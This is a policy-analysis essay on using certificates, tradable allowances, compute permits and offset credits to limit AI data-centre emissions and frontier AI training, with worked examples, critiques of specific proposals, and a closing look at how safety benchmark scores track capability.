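In July 2026, the GHG Protocol's board asked for further work on several market-based approaches instead of adopting the proposal. In *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026), Argus Media expected a second consultation later that year and a new standard in 2027. By August, Nellissery and Todea expected no consultation before the second quarter of 2027, which makes a final standard in 2027 less likely. In November, Google's *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* still described the GHG Protocol as evaluating hourly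 reporting.

The Science Based Targets initiative, which sets standards for corporate climate targets, has moved faster. It will require major energy users to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation each hour, according to *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* (Wright, 2026). Trellis notes that achieving an hourly match remains optional for now.

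### What the largest companies report

Microsoft's accounts show how much a company's reported emissions can depend on certificates. In February 2025, Microsoft stopped buying "spot" certificates, which come without a long-term contract. Its *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) calls the certificates it stopped buying "non-additional" and says the company would rather invest in new power. The next table, from Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026), compares the fiscal years that ended in June 2024 and June 2025.

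| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity used (million MWh) | 29.8 | 37.0 | +24% |
| Location-based emissions (million tonnes) | 10.0 | 12.0 | +21% |
| Market-based emissions (million tonnes) | 0.26 | 2.71 | More than tenfold |

The certificates had greatly lowered Microsoft's earlier market-based figure. By the company's own description, they had not led to new clean power, so giving them up should have had little effect on actual emissions. Doing so made its accounts more accurate, but its reported total emissions rose by 25%, and the larger Scope 2 figure made up more than half of that increase. A company that cared only about its reported total would have kept buying the certificates.

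Microsoft and Alphabet both still report that they matched 100% of their electricity with renewable energy in 2025. Both count the renewable share of the power that local grids already supply toward this figure. The percentages are global annual totals, which can hide large differences between regions. Two-thirds of Alphabet's market-based emissions came from Asia-Pacific, although most of its location-based emissions were in North America.

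Google also measures how much of its electricity is carbon-free hour by hour. According to S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026), the carbon-free share for its data centres fell from 66% in 2024 to 65% in 2025, and was only 13% in Asia-Pacific. The data centres' electricity consumption rose by 38.4% to 42 million MWh. If the company's average weights each site by its consumption, the electricity not matched hourly with carbon-free power rose from about 10.3 million MWh to 14.7 million, an increase of more than 40%. Over the same period, Google's market-based emissions fell by 3%.

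Google attributes that fall mostly to its long-term contracts and partly to hourly certificates from a new market. The market opened in October 2025 in PJM, the grid region covering the US Mid-Atlantic, and trading volume has since grown by 437%. Prices are higher in the evening, when solar power fades, which is a reason to build batteries. In one pilot, a battery operator earned certificates for shifting solar power to the hours when Google needed it. But these certificates can come from a plant that would have run anyway, so buying them may solve the timing problem without adding clean power.

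Long-term contracts can also take years to deliver electricity. Google signed contracts for a record 12 gigawatts of clean energy in 2025, according to its *2026 Environmental Report* (2026). But its recent deals include a nuclear plant in Iowa that is due to restart in 2029 and a set of small reactors in Tennessee that should follow between 2030 and 2035. S&P Global (2026) found that about half of Microsoft's contracted carbon-free capacity was still in planning. Until these plants start running, other power stations have to supply the electricity.

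Google also claims to have avoided more than 58 million tonnes of emissions in 2025, about three times the 18.8 million tonnes it reported emitting. It compares its actual emissions with a scenario in which it hadn't taken steps such as making its hardware and software more efficient. A fast-growing company can therefore avoid more emissions each year by this measure while its actual emissions rise. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that Google's total emissions rose by 18%, largely because of chip and server manufacturing. Certificates for Google's own electricity don't cover those manufacturing emissions.

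Meta matches its global electricity use over the year and doesn't aim for hourly matching. Its head of clean energy told S&P Global's *ET Highlights* (2026) in November that the company prefers plants on the same grid but has sometimes had to be flexible because it is expanding so fast. Meta had contracts for 32.2 gigawatts, the third-largest total after Amazon and Microsoft.

These purchases have helped to finance a lot of clean power, but emissions haven't fallen. In the September edition of S&P Global's *ET Highlights* (2026), Adair Turner, who chairs the Energy Transitions Commission, said that growth in renewables was largely meeting unexpected new demand, including from AI, instead of replacing coal. Coal and gas still met much of that demand, and global emissions had levelled off.

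### Tradable allowances for running AI models

Certificates don't limit how much electricity a company uses. Bornstein and Bedi propose to limit that use with tradable allowances for inference, which means running finished AI models for customers. The scheme would cover companies that use more than a set number of floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. Each company would receive free allowances for a year's power use. It could sell or save any it didn't need and would pay a heavy penalty for exceeding its allowances.

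The regulator would calculate each company's allowances with this formula:

A = O × B × C

O is the company's output, measured in FLOPs. B is the benchmark, the amount of power that the regulator allows per FLOP. C is an assistance factor, normally 1, that the regulator can raise for companies that use clean energy or lower for those that use fossil fuels. (The paper measures B in watts per FLOP, but a watt is a rate of energy use, so a working rule would need joules per FLOP.)

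Suppose the benchmark is 1 unit of power per unit of compute, and C is 1. A company that performs 100 units of compute gets 100 allowances. If it needs 1 unit of power for each unit of compute, it uses all its allowances. A more efficient company that needs only 0.8 units of power has 20 allowances left to sell. This rewards efficiency, and the hope in the paper is that small companies with efficient models will earn money by selling allowances to larger rivals.

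### Does the scheme cap the total?

Each company's allowances grow with its own output. If the first company doubles its compute to 200 units, its next allocation is 200 allowances, and it can double its power use without buying any. The efficient company could use its 20 spare allowances to expand from 100 to 125 units of compute, and its next allocation would then be 125. Averaging over two years, a European example in the paper, would slow this growth but not stop it.

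When C is 1, the total number of allowances is the benchmark multiplied by the industry's total compute. That number falls only if the benchmark falls faster than compute grows. If the regulator cuts the benchmark by 20% while compute grows by 50%, the total rises by 20%. A falling benchmark only reduces the power allowed for each FLOP, though Bornstein and Bedi expect it to reduce the number of FLOPs. They also mention that Google cut its emissions per prompt more than 30-fold while the industry's total emissions kept rising.

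The scheme is therefore closer to the baseline-and-credit design in the first section than to cap-and-trade. The paper's warning that credit programmes let total emissions rise also applies to its formula, since a new company receives allowances for the output it adds.

A regulator could fix this by setting the total number of allowances first. If the formula gives the companies 150 allowances between them and the limit is 100, each would get two-thirds of its formula amount. The allowances could still be free, but a company that grew would have to become more efficient or buy allowances from others.

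### The price that the model assumes

Bornstein and Bedi support the proposal with a model of a single company, which chooses how many FLOPs, x, to use in a year. Its benefit is

−x^(−k) − ax

The first term represents the AI model's errors, which shrink as the company uses more compute, and k sets how quickly. The second is the cost, at a per FLOP. The company adds compute until one more FLOP costs as much as the improvement is worth, which happens at

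x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

With tradable allowances, the company can sell the right to use a FLOP at price b. Each FLOP it uses now costs it a plus the b that it could have earned, so its use falls to

x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1))

With k = 1 and a = b = 0.01, use falls from 10 FLOPs to about 7.1. A company with allowances for 10 FLOPs would sell allowances for about 2.9 and be better off than without the scheme. A company gains if its allowances cover more than about 8.3 FLOPs and loses if they cover fewer.

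The paper calls this a proof that companies will use less compute, but it assumes that b, the price of an allowance, is above zero. Suppose every company is like this one and has allowances for 10. They all want to sell 2.9 and nobody wants to buy, so the price falls to zero and each company goes back to using 10.

In a market of identical companies, each company can use at most F FLOPs, the number its allowances cover. The price therefore settles at k/F^(k+1) − a, or at zero if that is negative. The table applies this formula with the same values of k and a.

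| FLOPs that each company's allowances cover | Price of an allowance | FLOPs used |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 8 | 0.0056 | 8 |
| 7.1 | 0.01 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 5 |

The price of 0.01 is correct only if the regulator issues allowances for about 7.1 FLOPs per company. The regulator's limit then causes the reduction, and the price reflects that limit. Under the proposed formula, however, a company exactly at the benchmark that used 10 FLOPs would get allowances for 10, so the price would be zero. The Los Angeles pollution market had a similar problem with spare allowances in its early years.

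A stricter benchmark would give the allowances a price. The paper mentions schemes that set the benchmark at 90% of the average company's figure or at the level of the most efficient tenth. But the model treats a company's allowances as a fixed number, while the formula ties them to output. If allowances cover 90% of past use, each FLOP today earns the right to 0.9 FLOPs later, so a FLOP costs only 0.1b extra if we ignore the delay. At the same allowance price, use then falls from 10 to about 9.5, instead of to 7.1 as it would with fixed allowances. The company still saves the full value of an allowance when it uses less power per FLOP, so the scheme gives it a much stronger reason to become efficient than to use less compute.

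### Why the allowances are free and training is exempt

Bornstein and Bedi want free allowances because companies might otherwise move to countries without the scheme, which they call "AI leakage". This could happen, since a company can answer many questions from a data centre abroad. They would give more allowances to companies that produce more, because equal shares would force a company with hundreds of millions of users to turn some of them away. But free allowances discourage relocation mainly because a company gets more of them by producing more at home, which also lets the total number of allowances grow. A scheme with a fixed total would need another safeguard against relocation, such as requiring allowances for answers that foreign data centres send to domestic users, much as California does for imported electricity.

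They exempt training because they consider a limit on all AI development harsh, unrealistic and damaging to research. They also argue that inference brings in most of the revenue and accounts for an outsized share of emissions. By their own estimates, though, training one leading model takes close to 10^27 FLOPs, about as many as OpenAI uses in a year to answer prompts. Companies could also use the same chips for either purpose, so power saved on inference could go into training. (The next section discusses permits for training.)

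The assistance factor, C, can also increase emissions, even when it is meant to reward clean energy. Suppose a company that runs on hydropower would normally get 100 allowances, but the regulator sets its C at 1.2, so it gets 120. It uses 100 and sells the other 20 to a company that runs on coal power, which can then use 20 more units of power. Emissions can rise because an allowance covers a unit of power regardless of how it was generated.

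### Capping the power stations instead

A carbon cap on power stations avoids both problems because it counts emissions and covers electricity for both training and inference. In the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a carbon market shared by several US states, a power station that burns more gas to supply a data centre must obtain allowances for the extra carbon dioxide. Virginia, the country's densest data-centre market, had rejoined the initiative by the third quarter of 2026. S&P Global reports that the auction that quarter cleared at a record price of $37.65 per allowance, though data centres are only one of many influences on it.

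If demand for AI grows under such a cap, the price of allowances rises and other electricity users or power stations have to adjust. The scheme is weakest at its border, because a data centre in Virginia can draw power from a neighbouring state outside it. If a data centre contracts for a new solar farm that replaces gas power inside the capped area, the gas plants need fewer allowances and other plants can use the spare ones. Total emissions then stay the same unless somebody retires the spare allowances or the states lower the cap.

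## Tradable permits for AI training compute

A carbon cap on power stations limits the emissions of AI data centres, but a developer with enough clean electricity could still train models as large as it liked. Some researchers therefore want to cap compute, the processing used to train and run AI models. The allowances Bornstein and Bedi propose don't cover training, so a limit on frontier training runs, which produce the most capable models of their time, would need separate permits.

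Compute is easier to count than the other ingredients of AI. People can copy data, algorithms and finished models at almost no cost. But advanced chips are physical objects that only a few factories can make, and cloud companies already bill customers by the hour for them. The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes compute as one of the most promising ways to check what AI developers are doing.

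Like other allowances under a cap, compute permits need no baseline. But the harm depends on what a model can do, and developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability.

### Permits weighted by risk

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a February 2026 article for the World Economic Forum, Christoph proposes a cap on the compute used for "high-stakes" training runs. A regulator would identify these runs by their size and by signs of what the models could do. It would set the total compute available for them in each period and issue tradable permits in units of compute. Random audits and escalating penalties would enforce the scheme.

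The number of permits a developer owes would also depend on risk. Independent evaluators would assess its safeguards and the danger of misuse, and the regulator would turn their findings into a multiplier of its compute. Suppose there are 100 permits and two developers that each want to use 50 units of compute. The careful one has a multiplier of 0.8 and owes 40 permits. The other has a multiplier of 1.25 and owes 62.5, so together they are 2.5 permits short. If a permit costs $10 million, the second developer can save $125 million on permits by improving its safeguards enough to lower its multiplier to 1.

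But the multiplier lets total compute grow under a fixed number of permits. If both developers reduce their multipliers to 0.5, the same 100 permits cover 200 units of compute. Total risk stays level only if the evaluators are right that each unit has become half as dangerous. If they set the multipliers too low, risk rises, and developers have an incentive to argue for low multipliers, just as sellers of offset credits argue for a high baseline. The regulator could prevent this rise in risk by rescaling the multipliers so that they always average 1. Total compute would then stay at 100, and better safeguards would only shift the need for permits from one developer to another.

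Christoph gives no figure for the cap and no formula for the multiplier. He concedes that "compute is not harm" and that permits would need other safety rules alongside them. He points out that the European Union issued too many allowances when it opened its carbon market in 2005, and the price crashed. Regulators later tightened the cap, and covered emissions have fallen by roughly 47%. AI regulators may not have as long to correct their mistakes, since Christoph thinks the rules set in the next two or three years will last for a generation.

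### Permits to build chips and robots

A second proposal would require permits to make chips, regardless of how the chips are later used. It comes from *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. In the scenario's "Plan A", the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, AI smarter than humans in every way, until 2040. In its announcement, the group says that it recommends this plan but does not predict it, and that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the two governments did nothing.

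The permits are meant for a later stage, when AI runs much of industry. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) quotes the passage that describes them. Countries would restrict AI-run industry to special economic zones and cap their total production of robots and compute. Governments would auction the permits, companies could trade them, and the revenue would go to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend".

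*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes a rule that production may grow no more than fourfold a year. It also quotes United States caps for 2032 of 80 million robots and 5 billion "H100-equivalents", each equal to the processing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. A permit for one robot costs about $200,000. If the government sold all 80 million at that price, it would raise $16 trillion, or about $46,000 for each of 350 million people, which is close to the $45,000 dividend that the review gives for that year.

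A cap that grows fourfold a year lets the total keep rising. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used for frontier AI already grows at that rate, doubling every six months. The cap would therefore slow growth only if AI-run factories could otherwise expand faster, as the scenario assumes. A podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox puts the limit at one doubling a year, apparently for the whole economy, but that would still allow a thirtyfold rise in five years.

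Plan A limits AI's abilities in another way, through a ceiling on capabilities. The two countries raise it together, then pause in the mid-2030s at the level of top human geniuses, according to *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a blogger who contributed some of the plan's writing. The limits on industry are meant to keep one country's economy from far outgrowing the other's, which could start another arms race. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese one by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would rise about ninefold within a decade.

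*Plan A by AI 2040* describes dividing the cap between countries as the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. A limit per person would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to a limit based on the number of robots each country already has. The firms in Los Angeles had similar reasons to fight over their allocations, but unlike the two governments, they had a regulator that could overrule them.

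### Chips, chip-hours or calculations?

Each proposal needs a unit for its permits. The unit could be chips manufactured, hours that chips run, or floating-point operations (FLOP) in one training run.

| Unit | Where the regulator counts it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made | At the factory | Chips that already exist, and what owners do with new ones |
| Chip-hours | At the data centre | Differences in speed between chips, and the purpose of the work |
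| FLOP in one run | In the developer's records | The number of runs, and improvements made after training |

Counting chips is the simplest way to track training compute because so few factories make them. But a company can use a chip to train a dangerous model or to answer homework questions, and the permit costs the same either way. The regulator also can't quickly reduce the number of chips in use, because those already in data centres would keep running for years even if it stopped issuing permits.

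Chip-hours measure use, but a regulator has to convert hours on different chips into a common unit. Suppose a new chip does 2.5 times as much work per hour as an H100, while the official conversion rate is 2. A company with permits for 1,000 H100-hours can run the new chip for 500 hours and do 1,250 H100-hours of work, 25% more than its permits are meant to allow. The regulator would have to set a rate for each new chip, and probably different rates for different kinds of work.

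The FLOP used in a single run are the closest measure of the size of a model's training, but someone has to decide where the run begins. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* propose tracing every computation that could have changed a model's output. If a developer uses 9 units of compute to train a large model, then 1 more to train a small model on its answers, the small model's total is 10. This method suits a limit on each model, but it would overstate the total under a cap on all training, because ten small models trained on the same large model's answers would count its 9 units ten times.

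Chip-hour permits differ from compute futures, which fix today the price of processing at a later date. Suppose a developer expects to need a million chip-hours next year and buys futures at $2 an hour. If the price rises to $3, it pays $1 million more in rent and gains $1 million on the futures. The futures protect the developer from the price rise but don't require anyone to use fewer chip-hours. They could even increase total use, because a predictable price makes new data centres easier to finance.

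### A fixed cap that loosens every year

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. "Effective compute" accounts for this by multiplying the amount of physical compute by the efficiency of the algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a fixed cap of 100 physical units allows 300 units of effective compute after one year and 900 after two. To keep effective compute at 100, the regulator would have to cut the cap by two-thirds each year, to 33 physical units and then to 11.

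The right cut depends on how fast algorithms improve, and estimates differ. The think tank CNAS (2024) estimated that the efficiency of large language models was doubling roughly every eight to nine months, or growing by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8 a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts the factor at about 3.5 a year.

| Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute after two years under a fixed cap of 100 | Yearly cut needed to stay level | Cap after two years of cuts |
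|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (doubling every nine months) | 635 | 60% | 15.7 |
| 2.8 times (doubling every eight months) | 800 | 65% | 12.5 |
| 3 times | 900 | 67% | 11.1 |
| 3.5 times | 1,225 | 71% | 8.2 |

Small errors compound, even though the cuts look similar. If the regulator assumes 2.5 and the true figure is 3.5, effective compute grows by 40% a year despite the cuts, and after five years it is more than five times the intended level.

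The rate could also rise if AI systems take over more of the research. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research but are less sure how much such automation would speed up gains in AI capabilities.

The cap might slow the gains, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. In the model behind the 3.5 estimate, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of AI's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete. But *Cruxes for overhang*, an older LessWrong post, suggests that scarce compute would push developers to look for more efficient methods that they now neglect. If those methods also worked on larger training runs, relaxing the cap later could produce more capable models than steady growth in compute would have.

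*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, another LessWrong post, models a tenfold cut in compute. In the model, the growth rate of software efficiency equals research effort divided by a difficulty term, which increases as researchers use up the easier ideas. If effort falls to a tenth, progress at first falls to a tenth too. The gap then narrows, because the slower project still has easy ideas left when the faster one has run out. The model never requires researchers to start from scratch, so the post concludes that a real cut would probably cause a somewhat longer delay than the model predicts.

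The drift affects Plan A's permits most. If physical production grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute from new chips grows twelvefold. Even with no new permits, the chips already installed would do three times as much effective work after a year.

### Limits that developers can't trade

A fixed FLOP threshold, as in some draft treaties, limits the size of each training run and gives developers nothing to trade. If a treaty banned runs above 10^24 FLOP and training became three times as efficient each year, the largest legal run after four years would be as effective as a run 81 times as large on the day the treaty was signed. The threshold would have to fall by two-thirds a year to prevent this. A threshold also doesn't limit how many smaller runs developers carry out.

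LawAI's *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) recommends using compute thresholds as a first filter, then adding other tests, such as evaluations of what a model can do. This approach makes sense for deciding which models need scrutiny. A treaty that relied on the threshold alone would need a procedure for lowering it, and governments would have to agree on each reduction.

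Limiting the research behind the drift may be a better way to slow it. Lifland warns in a November 2026 post, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, that delaying only training runs would create a "software overhang". Developers would keep improving their algorithms while they waited, and AI could advance suddenly once regulators approved the next runs. Others might also steal or copy the unused improvements.

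A week later, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed capping the share of a company's compute that goes to "capabilities" research, which includes experiments on algorithms and data as well as training more capable models. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for this work and 19% to serve customers. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They consider this delay "most likely insufficient" to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

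A simple calculation gives a similar delay. If a company has 100 units of compute, the cap cuts its capabilities research from 64 units to 15. But if its total compute grows fourfold a year, 15% of that total will reach 64 units after about 13 months. Like the allowances that grow with output in Bornstein and Bedi's scheme, a cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research doesn't limit the total amount used.

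Making these limits tradable would also allow the leading project to grow while total research fell. Suppose five such companies each have 100 units of compute, used 64 for capabilities research before the cap, and may now use 15. If one company bought all the others' rights, it could use 75 units itself, more than it used before the cap, even though the industry total would have fallen by more than three-quarters, from 320 units to 75.

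If the main danger comes from the single most capable model, who holds the permits matters as well as how many there are, just as place mattered in Los Angeles. Christoph expects trade to move compute to its most valuable uses, which could well mean the largest training run. A tradable scheme would therefore need to limit how many permits any one developer can hold, which would remove some of the savings from trade.

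Other proposals also restrict companies directly. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on research compute, with a progressive tax below it and a limit on individual runs as a backstop. The tax would let companies choose how much compute to use below the cap, but they would have no permits to trade. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers letting companies automate AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. That limit wouldn't depend on a FLOP figure, so better algorithms wouldn't loosen it in the same way.

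### What inspectors would have to verify

To run a permit scheme, regulators have to establish how much compute a developer has and how the developer uses it. Lifland argues that nearly every plan to slow AI development requires this, including plans that call for safeguards instead of limits on compute. An auditor has to confirm that the company is using the compute the auditor can see as it claims, and that the company has no other compute.

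*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), the fuller version on the proposal's website, describes how a company would report its compute use. The company would log every job on its chips, convert the hours into a common unit, and sort the jobs into capabilities research and other work. It might then publish the totals every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the other work. An outside auditor would check the result.

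The sorting requires judgement, because a method that makes models more reliable may make them both safer and more useful. Dean and Larsen would count such work as capabilities research, but they admit that a crisp definition is hard to give. They argue that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6% even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reports 15% could be using 21%.

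Countries that distrust one another would need more than company reports. *Introducing Plan A* describes a plan in which the United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can inspect. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. The UN brief also discusses hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are changes to the hardware that could help to monitor or restrict its use.

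The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. With a threefold efficiency gain each year, the remaining 1.5% would match the effective compute of today's entire stock in just under four years, provided that its owners had the latest algorithms. The group calculates that a hidden project would still need more than a decade to achieve an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. This forecast is much less certain than a count of chips because it concerns secret research under rules that don't exist yet.

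### Chips in other countries

Training can move abroad more easily than a factory can, because a developer can rent chips in another country without moving its staff or buying any hardware. Suppose a country caps training at 100 units of compute, and one developer moves a 30-unit run to a foreign data centre. If it sells its 30 spare permits to a rival at home, the country still reports 100 units, but its developers now use 130.

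Controls on chip exports don't automatically cover renting, because the customer never takes delivery of a chip. A US rule of 16 November 2026 concerns this gap for chips abroad that Chinese firms rent. A restriction on renting doesn't apply to chips that Chinese companies make and use at home. It also doesn't limit how many chips are in use, so a data centre that turns away a Chinese developer can rent the same chips to somebody else. The total compute in use worldwide may therefore stay the same even if everyone complies.

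Any rule on renting is also harder to enforce than one on shipments. The cloud company has to know who its customer is, who owns that customer and whether the customer is acting for another firm. The government that made the rule may have to rely on foreign companies and regulators for that information.

A country could instead require permits for every model sold in its market, wherever the developer trained it. It would then need reliable records of the compute used abroad, and the rule wouldn't cover models used only in other countries. Christoph suggests that groups of countries recognise one another's audits, which would help with the records. Plan A deals with the border problem by bringing the countries that control chip production into one agreement and offering the rest a share of the benefits.

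In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman accepts that large data centres and chip production are comparatively easy to observe. But he argues that Plan A treats smaller countries as convenient locations and assumes away the conflicts over their participation. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the sudden cooperation between world leaders to a fairy tale. These objections apply less to a national scheme like compute reallocation, but such a scheme leaves foreign developers free to catch up.

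### Power, surveillance and slower benefits

Permits could concentrate power because the richest developers can pay the most for them. A leading company might even buy permits it doesn't need in order to keep them from smaller rivals. Fist and colleagues want governments to avoid creating a regulatory system that could concentrate power in a few companies, and they are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm.

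Plan A would make AI research public, so that dozens of companies could catch up with the leaders, and would share the permit revenue. Publishing the research would also weaken the incentive to race for better algorithms, since no company could keep its discoveries to itself. But everyone would get each efficiency gain, including anyone with hidden chips. Growiec and colleagues add that selling permits spreads only the income from robots and compute, while ownership stays concentrated. But they think permit payments are harder to evade than an ordinary tax, because companies must pay before they build.

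The agreement could also concentrate power among states. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A would ban a training practice once a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", considered it unsafe. The strongest countries could then decide what everyone else may do.

Christoph warns that governments could use the monitoring system to spy on private innovation. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies by comparing it to existing controls on some medicines. The comparison is persuasive as long as a dangerous model requires a huge data centre, because inspectors can then leave ordinary computers alone. But the post acknowledges that if production of consumer hardware were on course to roughly double, Plan A might have to cap consumer chips too, or have them redesigned so that people couldn't train AI on them.

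This objection grows stronger as algorithms improve, because smaller collections of chips become dangerous. *Introducing Plan A* concedes that stopping algorithmic progress entirely could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions". That is one reason the plan is to finish the safety work within a decade or two instead of maintaining the limits indefinitely.

The third objection is that slower AI means later cures and less growth. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor, and Rodriguez and Cox report that in Plan A's scenario the economy grows by about 85% a year by 2032 or 2033. The reviewer on LessWrong thinks 30 to 60% is more likely, which would still be far faster than any large economy grows today. But this reply depends on AI becoming as powerful as its proponents expect. If progress were modest, the limits would delay useful models without preventing a disaster.

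Compute reallocation can be defended without such forecasts. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company that cuts capabilities research to about 20% of its compute can raise the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. People would wait longer for the next model but could use the current one much more.

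## Could a credit offset the growth of AI capabilities?

Compute permits divide a fixed total, so a developer that wants to train a larger model must get permits from someone else. An offset credit would let it use compute beyond that total by paying for a reduction elsewhere. A developer with permits for 100 units of compute could use 120 if it paid another company to destroy chips or funded enough research on AI safety.

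Nobody appears to have published a worked-out scheme of this kind, though a few proposals come close. Under Christoph's risk-weighted permits, a developer with better safeguards needs fewer permits, but it can't buy safety credits from others. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) recommends catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster happens. Selling such a bond spreads the financial loss, but it makes the disaster less likely only if the terms push developers to adopt tougher safety standards, which is the article's aim. Some people have informally suggested that employees of AI companies donate part of their salaries to safety causes to make up for their work, but there is no agreed figure for how much safety a dollar buys.

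Any test therefore has to use a hypothetical design. Suppose a regulator caps the compute for frontier training runs and lets developers exceed the cap with credits, which companies can earn in four ways:

- Retiring chips: a company destroys chips that could have trained a model.
- Cancelling a training run: a developer drops a large model that it had planned.
- Moving compute to safety research: a developer uses chips to study how to make models safe instead of more capable.
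- Funding defences against misuse: a company pays for protection against the harm that people could do with AI, such as fraud or cyberattacks.

### Retired chips and cancelled runs

Credits for retired chips would be the easiest to verify, because an inspector can count the chips that go into a shredder. But owners scrap old chips anyway once newer ones do more work for the same electricity. Suppose a company destroys 10,000 chips that it would have used for one more year, while the regulator assumes they would have lasted five. The company earns credits for 50,000 chip-years of processing but reduces processing by only 10,000, so the offset ratio would have to be 5 to keep the total from rising. The credits for scrapped cars in Los Angeles had the same weakness.

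The regulator could grant credits only for scrapping new chips, which no owner would scrap without payment. A developer would then in effect have to buy one chip to destroy for each chip it used, and few would pay that much if they could get credits more cheaply. The credit seller could also replace the chips it scrapped, unless the regulator limited chip production too.

A cancelled training run leaves even less for a regulator to inspect. A developer could announce three large runs, cancel the two it never meant to start and sell the credits. The chemical factories that made extra HFC-23 had to produce the gas before they could burn it, while a plan for a training run costs almost nothing. The regulator could ask for evidence, such as a signed contract for the chips. But a developer may also drop a fully prepared run because a smaller test went badly, and that cancellation would have happened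 without the credits. The developer will also use the chips for something else, and if that is another run, the harm has only moved within the company.

Under a cap without offsets, the developer could sell its spare permits without proving that it ever meant to use them. But this is ordinary permit trading, which doesn't let anyone exceed the cap.

### Safety research and defences

A credit for safety research needs a rate for converting safety research into the capabilities work it offsets, which is *w* in the formula from the first section. Nobody knows how many chip-hours of safety research would offset one chip-hour of training a more capable model, or whether any number would.

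As with compute reallocation, it is hard to tell which research should count as an offset, because safety work can also make a model more capable. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls such side effects "capabilities externalities" and argues that safety research should improve safety beyond what would have happened by default. This is an additionality test with the default as its baseline.

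*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes tax credits for safety research and considers this labelling problem the most serious objection to them. Arbel replies that companies already have every reason to invest in capabilities, so designing elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy would be irrational. This reply is much weaker for offset credits. A false claim for tax relief costs the public money, but a false offset credit permits a larger training run, which could be worth far more to the developer than the subsidy.

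When a company funds defences, leakage abroad is less of a problem than it is for chips. Fixing flaws in widely used software, for example, protects people against every attacker, including those who use stolen or foreign models. But the defence has to match the danger. Better fraud detection at banks does nothing about a model that helps somebody make a biological weapon, so *w* would be zero and no ratio would be high enough. Additionality is also doubtful, because banks and software companies already spend money to protect themselves.

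Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes that governments encourage helpful AI, such as AI for forecasting and policy analysis, through subsidies, prizes and advance commitments to buy it. It would also restrict the most dangerous abilities, above all automating AI research, without letting developers earn exemptions by building helpful systems. It warns that, even without such exemptions, other people might turn a permitted model into a prohibited one by training it further.

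### What a safety score measures

A regulator could avoid judging the research itself by awarding developers credits when their models score higher on a safety benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks. But scores on many safety benchmarks also rise when a model simply becomes more capable.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured this link in *Safetywashing*. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score that combined its results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

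| What the benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday ethical considerations (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Resisting prompts that people wrote to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

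For comparison, the average correlation between two capability tests was 67.5%. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with general capability and training compute.

If the regulator issued credits for scores on TruthfulQA, a developer could train a larger model, collect credits for its better score and use them to train a still larger one. To prevent this, the regulator would have to subtract the gain expected from capability alone. If a new model scores 10 points higher than its predecessor, and models of its capability usually score 8 points higher, the developer would earn credits for only 2 points.

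The same correction causes a different problem for the benchmarks with negative correlations. Suppose a larger model would normally score 10 points worse on the biological weapons test, and the developer limits the fall to 2 points. The developer earns 8 points of credit against that baseline, although its new model is more dangerous than its last one. Credits for leaving forests uncleared have the same flaw.

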